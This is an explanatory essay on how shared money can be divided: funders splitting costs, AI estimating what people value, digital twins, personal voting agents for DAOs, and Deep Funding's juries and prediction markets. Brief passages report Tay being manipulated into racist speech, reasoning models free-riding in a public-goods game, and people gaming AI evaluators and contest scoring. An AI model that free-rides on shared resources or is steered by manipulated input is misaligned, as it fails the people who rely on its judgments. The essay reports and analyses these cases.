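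When two funders want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. Suppose Ana is giving $300,000 in total and wants a clinic to get up to $100,000, while Ben is giving $100,000 in total and wants it to get up to $150,000. Ana pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and Ben pays $25,000. Ben then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so each contributes $75,000. Funders can see what everyone would pay before they commit any money. If one of them changes what they want funded or how much they are giving, the others can respond, and the round ends only when everyone approves. Anyone who then doesn't pay within two months can't take part again.

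Nobody can veto another funder's grant. Habryka wants people with very different views to be able to share the cost of what they agree on, so the platform has no equivalent of negative contributions. If one funder pays for a campaign and another pays for an opposing campaign, both grants can go ahead.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. The funders included Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and two funds that planned to give about $2 million each. Lightcone Commons has since announced that the round's grants are decided. Readers can't tell from a list of grants whether the funders were candid, because a project that a funder secretly wanted looks the same as one that the funder had no interest in.

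The rule does give them a reason to hide their interest. Suppose Ana and Ben each have $100,000. A dollar spent on a clinic is worth $1.50 to each of them, until the clinic has the $100,000 it needs. Ana also cares about a museum and Ben about a school, and a dollar for either is worth $1 to the person who cares about it. If both put the clinic first, each pays $50,000 for it and has $50,000 left. If Ana leaves it off her list, Ben pays for all of it, and she can give everything to the museum.

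| | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Both put the clinic first | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Ana leaves the clinic off her list | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Ana lists the clinic but brings only $25,000 | $230,000 | $170,000 |
| Both leave the clinic off | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Ana can also reduce her share of the clinic's bill without hiding what she wants. If she puts the clinic first but brings only $25,000 to the platform and gives the other $75,000 straight to the museum, her share falls from a half to a fifth. She also avoids the 5% fee on that $75,000. Evaluators can do something similar with other people's money by leaving out projects that they expect their colleagues to recommend.

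This is harder to do because the platform shows funding orders to all funders and evaluators by default. Ben could see that the clinic was missing from Ana's list and take it off his own until she put it back. Rounds are due every three months, so Ben would have more chances to respond and Ana would have a reputation to protect. But her list shows only what she says she wants, and if she can convince Ben that she will never pay for the clinic, his best choice is still to pay for it alone. Lightcone Commons says the split is "not a perfect algorithm" but defends it as good enough.

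The platform also protects some people who give early. Funders can give a trusted person a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to the project goes back into the budget. The early giver therefore loses the money only if the other funders don't agree that the project deserved it.

Splitting the bill works best for projects that somebody would have put near the top of their list anyway, and it can miss compromises like Z. People rank projects in their funding orders as if they were the only funder, so Ana and Ben would list X, Chi would list Y, and Z would get nothing. Even if Ana allowed for the shared bill, she would still put X first. With equal budgets, she would pay a third of each dollar for Z and get $1.80 of value for every dollar she spent, while she would pay half of each dollar for X and get $2. Under the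 Nash product rule, she pays only 30 cents of each dollar for Z, and Chi, who has more to gain from the compromise, pays 40 cents.

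## An AI that infers what people want instead of asking them

Every rule so far relies on what people report or how much they give, and almost all give somebody a reason to hold back. An AI that talked with people and saw how they lived might not need to ask what they want. It could then charge Lindahl prices, which otherwise fail when people misreport their values. If the AI inferred that a is 30 for Ana, 20 for Ben and 10 for Chi, it could bill them $1,800, $1,200 and $600.

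This argument holds only if the AI's estimates are accurate enough to base people's bills on, and if people can't change those estimates by behaving differently.

### How a rough guess can keep people honest

Krajbich et al. (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value*, tested a version of this idea by scanning the brains of ten people over 50 rounds. In each round, the person learned what a shared project would be worth to them, either $2 or less, or between $8 and $10. The person then reported a high or low value, and software guessed from the scan which was true. Anyone whose report disagreed with the guess paid a higher tax.

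People reported honestly almost every time, and the groups earned 93% of the highest possible surplus. The best rule without a scanner would have earned 23%, if it also had to balance the budget, reward honesty and let people refuse. Yet the software was right only 56% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. (The researchers had told people to expect 60%.)

A guess this weak helps because the allocator can use it to offer a bet. Suppose Chi's a is either 10 or zero, and the guess is right 60% of the time. The allocator pays Chi $800 if the guess agrees with Chi's report and charges Chi $1,200 if it doesn't. If Chi is honest, the bet costs nothing on average, since 0.6 × 800 = 0.4 × 1,200. A false report wins only 40% of the time and loses $400 on average, which cancels the $400 Chi would gain under Lindahl prices by claiming no interest. *Neurometrically Informed Mechanism Design* (Krajbich,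 2011) proved that a rule can be efficient, truthful, balanced and voluntary if it uses any signal with some information about people's values. No rule that relies on reports alone can be all four.

"Voluntary" means only that nobody expects to lose on average. Even if honest, Chi would lose the bet 40% of the time and would then pay $1,800 in total for something worth $1,200. If the guess were right only 51% of the time, the stakes would have to rise to about $10,000.

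The bet also assumes that Chi can't influence the guess. That is reasonable for a brain scan, but an AI that reads messages is easier to fool. If Chi reports zero and spends the year acting uninterested, the guess will tend to match the lie.

### An estimate that people can change

If an estimate depends on Chi's behaviour, that behaviour acts as a report, and the earlier calculation of the best false report still applies. If Chi could get the AI to lower its estimate from 10 to 9, Chi's net gain would rise from $600 to $649. The same change would earn Ben $39 and Ana $29, so Chi, who cares least about the project, gains the most from seeming to care even less. Skipping a public meeting or not asking a chatbot about the new clinic might be enough to lower the estimate.

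The incentive disappears only if nothing Chi does affects Chi's own estimate. An allocator could achieve this by basing the estimate on other people of the same age in the same neighbourhood. Antonio Rangel, one of the brain-scan researchers, suggested something similar in Caltech's announcement of the experiment. A government deciding on a new highway could scan a random sample of the people who would benefit, instead of holding a vote. Nobody outside the sample could then affect the decision.

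But the less an estimate depends on Chi, the less it can distinguish Chi from the neighbours. If the allocator assumed that all three people were average, with an a of 20, it would still spend $3,600, but it would charge each of them $1,200, the equal split that left Chi with no gain.

Alternatively, the allocator could keep its estimates and change what it charges people. Under the VCG mechanism without cost shares, Chi would lose $1 by getting the estimate lowered from 10 to 9. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies this kind of payment to preference-based learning, a field that has largely assumed people tell the truth. But Ana, Ben and Chi would again pay only $1,400 of the $3,600, and somebody else would have to pay the rest.

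### What mistakes cost

The AI will make mistakes even if nobody tries to mislead it. If it infers 25 for Chi when the true figure is 10, funding rises to $5,625 (75²) and Chi's share rises to a third, so Chi pays $1,875 for a benefit of $1,500.

| | Net gain if all estimates are right | If the AI takes Chi's 10 for 25 | If the AI takes Chi's 10 for zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1,800 | 2,250 | 1,500 |
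| Ben | 1,200 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Chi | 600 | −375 | 1,000 |
| Total | 3,600 | 3,375 | 3,500 |

The group loses only $225, the square of the error, but Chi is $975 worse off. Most of that $975 goes to Ana and Ben, who get a bigger project and pay a smaller share of its cost. On these curves, anyone whose value the AI estimates at more than double the true figure would be better off with no project.

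In a large group, errors in the estimates tend to cancel out in the total but not in each person's bill. Suppose there are a hundred people like each of the three, and every estimate is randomly 10 too high or 10 too low. The average loss is about $30,000 out of a possible surplus of $36 million. But about half of the people like Chi pay roughly what the project is worth to them, $120,000, and the other half pay nothing. Estimates can therefore be accurate enough to decide how big a project should be but too inaccurate to decide who pays for it.

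### How well AI predicts individuals

Researchers have begun to measure this with *digital twins*, language models that answer new questions as a particular person would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes twins of more than 2,000 people, built from their answers to 500 questions. The twins predicted further answers with about 72% accuracy. When people answered the same questions twice, their own answers matched about 82% of the time. That seems to be the limit for a twin's accuracy, and the twins reached 88% of it. More than a dozen ways of building the twins gave similar results.

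But a model can score well by predicting what most people would say. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could judge personality from a person's writing, and found that many guessed close to the population average or their own default. GPT-4, now a very old model, was the clearest exception, but only for some traits. A model that guesses near the average will be most wrong about people like Ana and Chi, whose bills should differ most from an equal share.

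More data alone may not fix this. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) uses the same 500 questions and argues that the key is knowing which answers are relevant to which prediction. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that no dataset fully captures a person, so a twin gives answers that somebody similar might have given.

It may also be hard for people to tell when their twin is wrong. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), 68 people, mostly academics, managers and students, predicted the results of five experiments for both humans and their twins. Their predictions were consistently less accurate for the twins.

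Most of these tests concern survey answers, but Lindahl prices require amounts of money. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues show how to derive amounts from choices in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026). They have a model act as a travel assistant and choose between options. If it is equally likely to book a $100 room without a view and a $120 room with one, its choices imply that the view is worth $20. They compare these amounts with estimates for people from economics research, but use those estimates only as a guide to size.

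An allocator would have to compare its estimate for Chi with what Chi would really pay. A hotel can see whether Chi pays the extra $20, but nobody sees Chi buy clean air, so there is little data for training or testing an AI on public goods.

An AI can predict perfectly what people will do and still misjudge what they value. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, calls this the *inversion problem* and gives the example of a smart pantry. Someone who eats Doritos whenever there are some in the house may wish there weren't any. Similarly, Chi may not have seen a doctor for years because the nearest one is too far away, and an AI could mistake this for a lack of interest in a clinic.

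### When people have to live with what they show

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) examines when people have a reason to mislead an AI that is watching them. In an ordinary *assistance game*, an AI helps one person and learns what they want from what they do, so that person benefits when it learns correctly. In a *multi-principal* assistance game, the AI serves several people and tries to maximise their total benefit, while each person wants it to favour them. In the version the paper studies most closely, which involves no payments, people first act for themselves, and the AI then infers their preferences and acts for everyone.

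Suppose the AI watches Ana and Ben set the thermostat in a shared office, then keeps it at the average of their choices. Ana likes 18 degrees and Ben likes 22. If Ana sets it to 18, Ben can bring the average to 22 by setting it to 26. In a second version of the work, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a computer can quickly find such exaggerations when the AI uses a method from a widely used family of learning methods. The AI therefore can't rely on it being too hard for people to work out how to lie.

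The philosopher Allan Gibbard had shown in 1973 that the problem is general. If a rule doesn't involve chance and always gives each person a strategy that is best whatever the others do, it must either restrict the group to two possible outcomes or let one person decide. Allowing chance adds little except rules such as drawing a name from a hat and letting that person choose. The VCG mechanism avoids this limit because it charges people money and assumes that every benefit has a money equivalent.

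Fickinger and colleagues escape in a different way. Gibbard's theorem treats a vote as costing nothing, but Ben has to sit in a room at 26 degrees while he misleads the AI. They write a person's payoff as

β × (benefit from their own actions) + (benefit from the AI's action),

where β measures how much the person's own actions matter compared with the AI's. Let M be the most that anyone can gain from an action, and γ the smallest difference between anyone's favourite action and their next best. A lie then costs at least βγ and gains at most M, so honesty is always best if β is greater than M/γ, whatever rule the AI follows.

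Suppose an AI watches the members of a community garden plant their own plots, then picks the crop for a shared plot for one season. Chi values a season of beans at 10, flowers at 9 and grass at 0. Chi might plant flowers instead of beans so that the AI is more likely to pick flowers over grass for the shared plot. Chi would lose 1 every season by doing this and could gain at most 10. If the AI watches for more than ten seasons, Chi would lose more by misleading it than Chi could gain.

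A smaller cost also helps. When three people vote on three options and break ties at random, a voter may want to abandon their favourite if the other two are split between the options that the voter likes less. Switching to the second choice makes it win instead of leaving a three-way tie. If a voter's values for the options add up to 1 and all combinations are equally likely, a third of them give a reason to switch. If voters also get one turn of whatever they vote for, only a ninth do. (The first version of the work reported a smaller improvement, but the later figures are correct.)

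Even when people act honestly, the AI can't learn everything about what they want from their actions. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Ana and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Ben. The middle option is best for the two together, but neither would choose it alone. Fickinger and colleagues suggest having people act in turn and rewarding only choices they haven't made before, so that they gradually reveal a full ranking. This method's guarantee about the group's total benefit weakens as the number of options grows.

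For shared projects, the main difficulty is the size of β. A clinic may last for thirty years, so for Chi, the benefit of misleading the AI about it could far outweigh a few months of inconvenience. Many public goods also have no private version, like the gardeners' own plots, that people could use to show what they want. Fickinger and colleagues describe the problems they study as fairly simple and the general question as open.

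Their approach works best where actions already have consequences. Pranksters taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make racist remarks within a day of its release in 2016. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts. By the same logic, an allocator should give more weight to how Chi spends money than to what Chi tells a chatbot.

### A separate agent for each person

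Chi has a reason to mislead an allocator that serves everyone, but much less reason to mislead an agent that serves only Chi. A loyal agent would still mislead the allocator on Chi's behalf, so personal agents can't replace a rule that makes it in people's interest to be honest. They can, however, make such a rule less tiring to use.

Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) built agents that question bidders in ordinary language before an auction of many items, described in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*. In simulations, the best design led to nearly efficient results with a fifth of the questions older methods needed. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) reports less mental effort and better results when agents help students choose university courses. Both papers deal with goods that people don't share. Students also know more about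 which courses would suit them than most residents know about what a flood barrier is worth.

An agent must also know whether to follow Chi's wishes or Chi's interests. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) observes that researchers usually judge AI representatives by how closely they match people's stated wishes, and argues for also considering agents that act in people's best interests. If Chi sees no need for a clinic but has early signs of diabetes, such an agent might report a high value for it. Under Lindahl prices, Chi would then get a large bill for something Chi had said was worthless.

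*Corrupted by Reasoning* shows how differently language models treat shared money when nobody tells them what to aim for. In each game, seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. Every round, each copy received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a pot, which grew by 60% before the players divided it equally. Players could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. In the table, free riding means contributing five tokens or fewer in a round.

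| | Average contribution out of 20 | Free riding |
|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last three models were built to reason at length, and they gave less. But o3-mini gave more on average when it reasoned more, so reasoning may not be the cause. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Even so, the budget of a town that relied on personal agents could depend on which company's model people used.

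**Equal budgets.** Richer people could also buy more influence through their agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving everyone's agent the same amount of a special currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power. People would have to give explicit permission, and large bids might need further approval. The aim is to pass philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *envy test*, which requires that nobody prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

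This test suits resources that people can divide. Everyone gets the same public good, so anyone who pays more than someone else will envy that person. Under Lindahl prices, Ana would envy Chi, who gets the same project for a third of the price. Only equal payments would pass the test, and Chi would then gain nothing from the project.

Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that equal budgets don't make agents equally good at bargaining. They cite early evidence that more capable assistants get better deals for their users. People who have no agent, or don't want one, would need another way to take part.

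A fixed budget is more useful when the group has to make many decisions in a row. In the scheme that Onyeze and colleagues designed for a shared telescope, an agent that exaggerates the value of one observation has fewer credits left for the next, so lying hurts the agent much as it does in the garden example.

Onyeze and colleagues also mention methods that link many decisions together, but these require detailed knowledge of how often people place a high or low value on a project. AI might supply this, since it seems to predict groups better than individuals. If the AI predicted that people like Chi strongly want about ten projects in every thirty, the allocator could require Chi to name ten. Chi could no longer claim to want nothing, but could still leave out the projects that others were sure to fund.

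In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin proposed personal AI agents for *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs), online groups that manage shared money by voting. DAOs face thousands of decisions and nobody has time to study them all, so few members vote. Under the proposal, each member would have an AI model trained on their past messages and stated values (Rodrigues, 2026, *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance*). The model would vote on routine matters and refer important ones to its owner. Cryptographic proofs would show that each voter was eligible without revealing who they were or how they voted, which would make bribery harder. Agents could also bet on which proposals would pass, to help filter out bad ones.

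*DAO-AI* (2025) reports that in an early test, an AI's votes matched the final decision about 93% of the time. *Toward Web 4.0* concludes from another early test, on 3,383 past proposals in eight DAOs, that language models can already approximate the median voter. But if most proposals pass, an AI that always voted yes would also score well. The tests also don't measure how well an AI represents members who often disagree with the majority, who most need an agent that doesn't vote like the median.

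BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* objects that people should express their values directly instead of having a machine interpret them. BeTrueCore is promoting its own, still unbuilt system, in which members would make seven decisions a day, so it wouldn't solve the shortage of time. In the same week, ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reported a related worry from Buterin himself, who warned against "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI. An agent that casts thousands of votes and refers only a few to its owner does lengthen that distance. How much it does so depends on how well the agent judges which votes matter.

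A simpler problem for funding decisions is that a yes or no vote doesn't show how much a project is worth to anyone, and the voter doesn't pay the bill. The proposed bets don't solve this, because they reward agents for predicting which projects will pass, and a project that passes may not be worth its cost.

### Consent and privacy

An allocator that estimates values from behaviour needs to know a lot about people's lives. The Stanford chapter uses Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* to explain why people's consent may not be enough. In this theory, whether sharing information is acceptable depends on who sends it, whom it is about, who receives it, what kind of information it is and what rules govern its further use. Chi may happily tell a health assistant about an illness to get advice. If the allocator uses the same conversation to raise Chi's bill for the clinic, the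 recipient and the purpose have changed, and Chi may stop asking for advice.

Refusing may not be a real choice either. If people who refused paid nothing, everyone would refuse. Suppose instead that the allocator treats them as average, with an a of 20. Ana refuses because that lowers her bill. Chi agrees to be watched because refusing would double Chi's price. The allocator can then infer that people who refuse are usually like Ana, and raise their assumed value to 30. Now Ben also has to give up his privacy to avoid being overcharged.

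### Checking the allocator

People who receive a bill will want to know that the allocator followed its own rule. If it publishes everyone's estimates, anybody can check the arithmetic, but everyone's values become public. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the bills follow from the estimates without revealing them. *Toward Web 4.0* describes DAO-Agent, a system that does something similar for AI agents working together. It calculates how much each agent contributed, then publishes a proof that costs up to 99.9% less to check than the calculation itself.

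However, such a proof covers only the step from estimates to bills. It can show that an estimate of 25 for Chi leads to a bill of $1,875, but not that the estimate is wrong. Only Chi knows that, and Chi would have the same reason to complain if the estimate were correct. If the allocator lowers the bill of anyone who complains, complaints become a way of reporting what people want, and everyone has a reason to complain. If it ignores complaints, Chi has to pay $375 more than the project is worth to them.

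An auditor could at least check the averages by choosing a few residents at random and asking them under a rule that rewards honesty, such as the VCG mechanism. If their answers added up to much less than the AI had estimated for them, the town would know that it was spending too much. This would help the town get the size of the clinic right, but Chi's neighbours still wouldn't know whether Chi's bill was fair.

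## AI systems that already help divide shared money

A town could check an AI's estimates by questioning a few randomly chosen residents. Deep Funding, which pays people who write free software, uses a small sample of human answers to choose between competing AI models. Vitalik Buterin started it with $250,000 and explained his reasoning in a February 2025 essay, *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. Owocki (2026) writes in *AI Agents and Public Goods* that Buterin wanted to avoid a future in which "AI becomes the government".

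### How Deep Funding works

Deep Funding estimates how much of the credit for one piece of software belongs to another, because nobody can say how much either has done for humanity. The organisers draw a *dependency graph*, which links each piece of software to the software it relies on. Ethereum is at the top. Below it are its core projects, such as the programs that run the network, and below those are thousands of code libraries that the core projects use. Each link carries a share of the credit.

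Money flows down the graph in proportion to these shares, and each core project's *originality* score sets how much it keeps. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the organisers' account of a later round, gives the example of a project that earns 10% of a $350,000 pool and has an originality score of 80%. The project keeps $28,000 of its $35,000, and the libraries it uses share the other $7,000.

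No panel could work out every share by hand, so anyone can enter a model that calculates a proposed share for each project. Jurors then compare a sample of project pairs, judging which project in each pair is more valuable and by what factor. The model that comes closest to their answers determines how the money is divided.

Suppose one model gives projects A, B and C shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a second model gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. A juror says that A is twice as valuable as B. The first model's shares match that ratio and the second's don't, so the first model wins. C then gets 10% instead of 20%, although no juror looked at C. A few hundred answers can settle thousands of shares this way, but only if a model that matches the jurors on the pairs they compared would also match them on the rest.

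The organisers began with a warm-up contest to predict funding in past rounds. It drew 15 entries for $20,000 in prizes, according to Karma, a company that makes software for tracking grants. For the main contest, Owocki reports a plan to give $170,000 to projects, $40,000 to the best model and $40,000 to the best open-source model. The terms later changed, and *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* offered entrants $30,000 and set aside another $20,000 for people who improved the contest's design.

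In a trial in late 2025, 30 models competed to divide money among 45 core projects, and the winning model set each project's share. Entrants did not need to know much about the software. The earlier contest rewarded predicting a jury's judgments, so one entrant, duemelin, scored well by leaving out external evidence about the projects and fitting the model to the contest's own data and scoring formula.

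### How far jurors agree

Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 comparisons. Some compared Ethereum's core projects, which are all important and hard to rank. Others compared code libraries, which range from essential components to minor tools. When two jurors judged the same pair, they chose the same project 63% of the time for core projects and 89% for libraries, compared with the 50% expected if they chose at random.

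If one project in each pair is more valuable and every juror has the same independent chance of spotting it, 63% agreement means that each juror is right about 76% of the time, and 89% agreement means about 94%. These figures rest on only 60 pairs of core projects and 28 pairs of libraries. They would overstate the jurors' accuracy if jurors shared biases, such as a liking for famous projects. Jurors who thought for longer did not make noticeably better decisions.

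Jurors had more trouble saying how much better one project was. Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jurors' app, analysed about 650 comparisons in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. The typical juror called the better project five times as valuable, but the shares that best fitted everyone's answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as a programming tool called Remix. After the organisers combined this with the other answers, Solidity was due about a quarter of all the money, a result the app gave the juror no way to see.

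A single extreme answer can greatly change how the money is split, depending on how the organisers combine the answers. Suppose three jurors say that A is worth 2, 2 and 999 times as much as B. Averaging the logarithms gives a ratio of about 16, so A gets 94% of the money that the two projects share. Taking the middle answer gives a ratio of 2, so A gets 67%.

In his notes on *Deep Funding*, David Gasquez, a data scientist who has competed in its contests, calls the effect of the choice of formula "very large". In one trial, the organisers used a formula that limits the influence of extreme answers, but it still gave 30% of the money to a collection of proposals for changing Ethereum. Jurors did not find that share reasonable. Gasquez wants a clear process for deciding who picks the formula and why.

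### Betting on what a jury would say

The organisers have since added a prediction market, in which people bet on the jury's answers. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta give several reasons for the change. One person can enter many models in a contest and hope that one does well, and every model must cover every project. A market requires people to back their opinions with money and lets them limit their bets to the projects they know.

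For the core projects, a dollar buys a set of tokens, one for each project. After trading ends, each token pays that project's share of the dollar according to the jury. A trader who expects the jury to award a project 3% can expect to make a cent by buying its token for 2 cents. Such purchases push the price towards 3 cents. The final prices, rather than the jury's own figures, set the projects' shares of the funding. For the libraries, the jury checks only some of the links, but traders don't know which ones, so they have a reason to price all of them carefully.

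Yeung and colleagues concede that a small jury will make random errors and may be biased, but argue that the market can correct for both. Traders can't predict random errors, so these shouldn't affect prices. If traders also don't know how the jurors are biased, their best strategy is to bet on what each project is really worth. The organisers can help by keeping the jurors' identities secret until trading ends.

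However, the organisers have published 628 comparisons from the trial, so anyone can study what jurors tend to favour. In May 2026 an entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* revised a model after checking it against earlier jury data. If jurors regularly award 3% to a famous project that deserves 2%, a trader who has noticed will pay up to 3 cents for its token, and the market will reproduce the jurors' bias.

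Traders in the trial bet more than $10,000 on their predictions. The organisers gave ten model builders money to trade with. Five of them made a profit and three made a small loss. The profits show only that those traders predicted the jury's judgments, though the organisers welcome them as a sign that people can earn money by judging public goods accurately. The organisers also supplied about $44,000 so that traders would always have someone to trade with, and got back about $38,000. They regard the $6,000 loss as the price of the information.

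### The $350,000 round

Gitcoin's round 24 used this market to divide $350,000 among 98 *repositories*, the online folders in which programmers keep a project's code. The AI model that won the trial contest chose 80 of 201 candidates, and people then removed 27 that were inactive or listed as apps in their own descriptions. The organisers carried over 44 repositories from the trial without checking them and added their own so that the scheme could help pay for itself. The model also set the starting prices.

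People kept control of the evidence used to settle the bets. Anyone with a registered Ethereum name could act as a juror, but a committee of three, including the organiser Devansh Mehta, decided which judgements counted. The organisers acknowledge that this committee "holds significant power", describe it as a stopgap and have asked for suggestions.

At the time of the progress report, the round had about 500 judgements from 50 people. Traders had bet only $1,500 on a market that was supposed to direct $350,000. The two leading projects had shares of 3.3% and 3.1%, or about $11,600 and $10,900. These shares were provisional because the market was to stay open until the end of Gitcoin's next round.

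The organisers argue that the market resists manipulation better than quadratic funding does. Under quadratic funding, a project caught using fake donors loses only its reputation. In the market, a project that bids up its own token loses money when the jury's answers come in, and other traders can profit by betting against it.

This defence works only in a busy market. Suppose a project could raise its share from 1% to 2% by buying $500 of its own tokens. It would gain $3,500 in funding and could lose at most $500 on the tokens. Other traders would have a reason to push the price back down, but no time to do so if the project bought at the last minute. Gasquez warns of such last-minute buying. The organisers say the money they supply to the market has too much influence on the result. Prices barely move if they put in too much and swing wildly if they put in too little.

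Deep Funding also replaces many donors with a few judges. Niemerg counts roughly 20 jurors who completed the whole process, or $17,500 of funding for each. Round 24's quadratic funding competition for similar tools had 1,028 donors and a $200,000 pool, or about $195 for each. If a juror's identity leaked, bribing that juror would therefore be much more worthwhile than bribing a donor. The donors also gave some of their own money, whereas jurors give only their time when they call a project valuable.

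The organisers reply that donors have no incentive to choose well, because they lose nothing if a project turns out badly. They recommend quadratic funding for discovering new projects and Deep Funding for comparing established ones. That division makes sense for software that only specialists can judge, such as the hidden infrastructure that donors neglected in round 24.

### When jurors see the AI's answer first

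Niemerg's app, Verdict, opened to the public in December 2025. Buterin shared the announcement, and many people visited, but only about 50 ever logged in. Most of the useful answers came from people Mehta had contacted personally, and the best came from calls where Mehta went through the questions with them. Niemerg concluded that the main obstacle was motivation rather than the app's design.

Niemerg therefore suggests that projects should get their money only after someone associated with them has served as a juror. This would bring in people who know the software well. But each would have a reason to rate their own project highly and its rivals poorly, which is the problem the VCG mechanism was designed to solve.

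Verdict makes jurors' work easier by showing them an AI-written summary of each project, the feature they liked most. It also shows them which project an AI would choose, by what multiple and why. Niemerg first tried having a language model imitate the ten most active jurors. The imitations tended to pick whichever project came first alphabetically and to give round multiples such as five, whatever the evidence implied. Niemerg then based the suggestions on a set of weights Gasquez had worked out, and instructed the model to depart from those weights less than 10% of the time.

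Niemerg says the suggestions were meant to help jurors calibrate their answers, not to tell them what to think. Other model builders were also invited to supply suggestions, but none had. But the jury is supposed to be an independent check on the models. If jurors lean towards suggestions from one competitor's weights, any model with similar weights will look more accurate than it is.

AI has even more influence over the libraries' shares. An AI agent searched the code of all 98 repositories and cut 13,099 possible links to 5,314 meaningful ones, at a cost of $10–15. Language models then compared the libraries in pairs and proposed a share for each. Verdict shows these shares to each project's maintainers, who typically correct four to seven of about 70 entries. Several maintainers said the AI had found the three to five most important libraries in nearly every case. This is useful evidence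 because they knew their software well, but asking them to name the libraries before seeing the list would be a stronger test.

The same AI-generated shares also set the starting prices in the market for libraries. If few people trade and maintainers change little, the AI's initial estimates will largely decide where the money goes. Entrants in the accompanying contest had a similar reason to stay close to the starting point. One wrote in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that the best strategy was to keep the initial weights as the main guide and carefully blend in other evidence.

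### Forecasting the grants

In a separate 2025 experiment, Gitcoin invited people to build AI models that would predict, but not control, how round 23 divided $1.5 million. Entrants had the 36 hours between the close of applications and the start of donations. Mehta's *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports that 11 models competed for $10,000 in prizes. Gasquez won with an error score of 0.016, compared with 0.034 for the weakest entry and about 0.04 for random guessing.

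The contest scored forecasts only on how close they came to the actual grants. Useful predictors included a project's number of contributors, how much each had given in earlier rounds and the enthusiasm the project attracted online. The models were therefore predicting popularity, which many round managers say quadratic funding rewards too much.

Mehta nevertheless sees several uses for such forecasts. Organisers could investigate a project that got far more than expected, though it may have done so because it had just produced something excellent. They could fall back on the forecast if fake donors had overwhelmed a round. They could also run "shadow rounds", in which a model estimates what a project would have received if it had taken part. But if organisers often used forecasts instead of donations, the models would soon be learning from old opinions.

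One reader replied to Mehta that they had seen no demand for simulated rounds and that the real test was whether anyone would pay for them. Mehta agreed that this was the hard question and said money for such trials was no longer available. Mehta also argued that a forecast's errors can be useful. A model may rate a popular but ineffective project lower than donors do, and funders can then choose between the model's list and the donors'. A model trained to judge effectiveness would be more likely to give such a project a lower rating than one rewarded for predicting donations. Mehta conceded that organisers still need a way to choose between lists without picking the one that favours their friends.

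### Half from donors, half from scores

AI was more closely involved in dividing the money in another part of round 23, which supported 50 environmental and community projects. Bryant and Aiyeloja (2025) describe it in *AI ImpactQF + Regen Coordination Global GG23 Retrospective*. The organisers divided $90,000 of the $96,000 pool by a mixed rule. Half of each project's result depended on the gifts of 579 donors, under CO-QF, and the other half on an impact score.

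Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, each read a project's application and progress reports, wrote an assessment and scored the project out of ten on five criteria. At least three people then reviewed each project after reading the AI assessments, and the average of their scores became the final one. The organisers used the remaining $6,000 for a further experiment with "AI politicians", agents built to divide money according to different political values.

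The mixed rule raised funding for some projects with few donors and lowered it for some popular ones with weak scores. It also spread the money quite evenly, with most projects receiving more than $1,000 and none as much as $4,000. Bryant and Aiyeloja consider this fair but admit that it may have under-rewarded the best projects. Scores out of ten tend to have this effect. If funding is proportional to the scores, a project that scores 9 gets only 1.8 times as much as one that scores 5, even if it does a hundred times as much good.

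The scores also reflected what the sponsors wanted, since two of the five criteria concerned the adoption of cryptocurrency networks and related tools. When a smaller round for Mediterranean projects borrowed the method, its applicants did worse on those two criteria, and its organisers asked for new criteria that gave more weight to social and ecological results. An AI can apply such criteria consistently, but it can't determine whether they are the right ones for a community.

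Bryant and Aiyeloja conclude that this kind of evaluation is "ready", although it still took a lot of manual work. They measured how the money was spread and how participants felt about the process. Nine people rated the round in a feedback form, giving it an average of 4.65 out of 5. Fairness of outcome scored lowest, at 4.3. Neither measure shows whether the highest-scoring projects did the most good. Gitcoin lists two other programmes that combined AI with human judgement. One offered up to $155,000 to 19 projects, and the other rewarded nine of 18 projects for what they had achieved since an earlier grant.

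### Writing for the evaluator

Buterin has warned that if AI allocates funding, people "will inevitably start hacking the algorithm". The easiest place to start is the application. The runner-up in the forecasting contest, Omniacs.DAO, built its model partly on projects' descriptions of themselves. This was harmless because the forecasts didn't affect anyone's grant. If organisers used the same model to divide money, applicants could study which phrases raised their predicted share.

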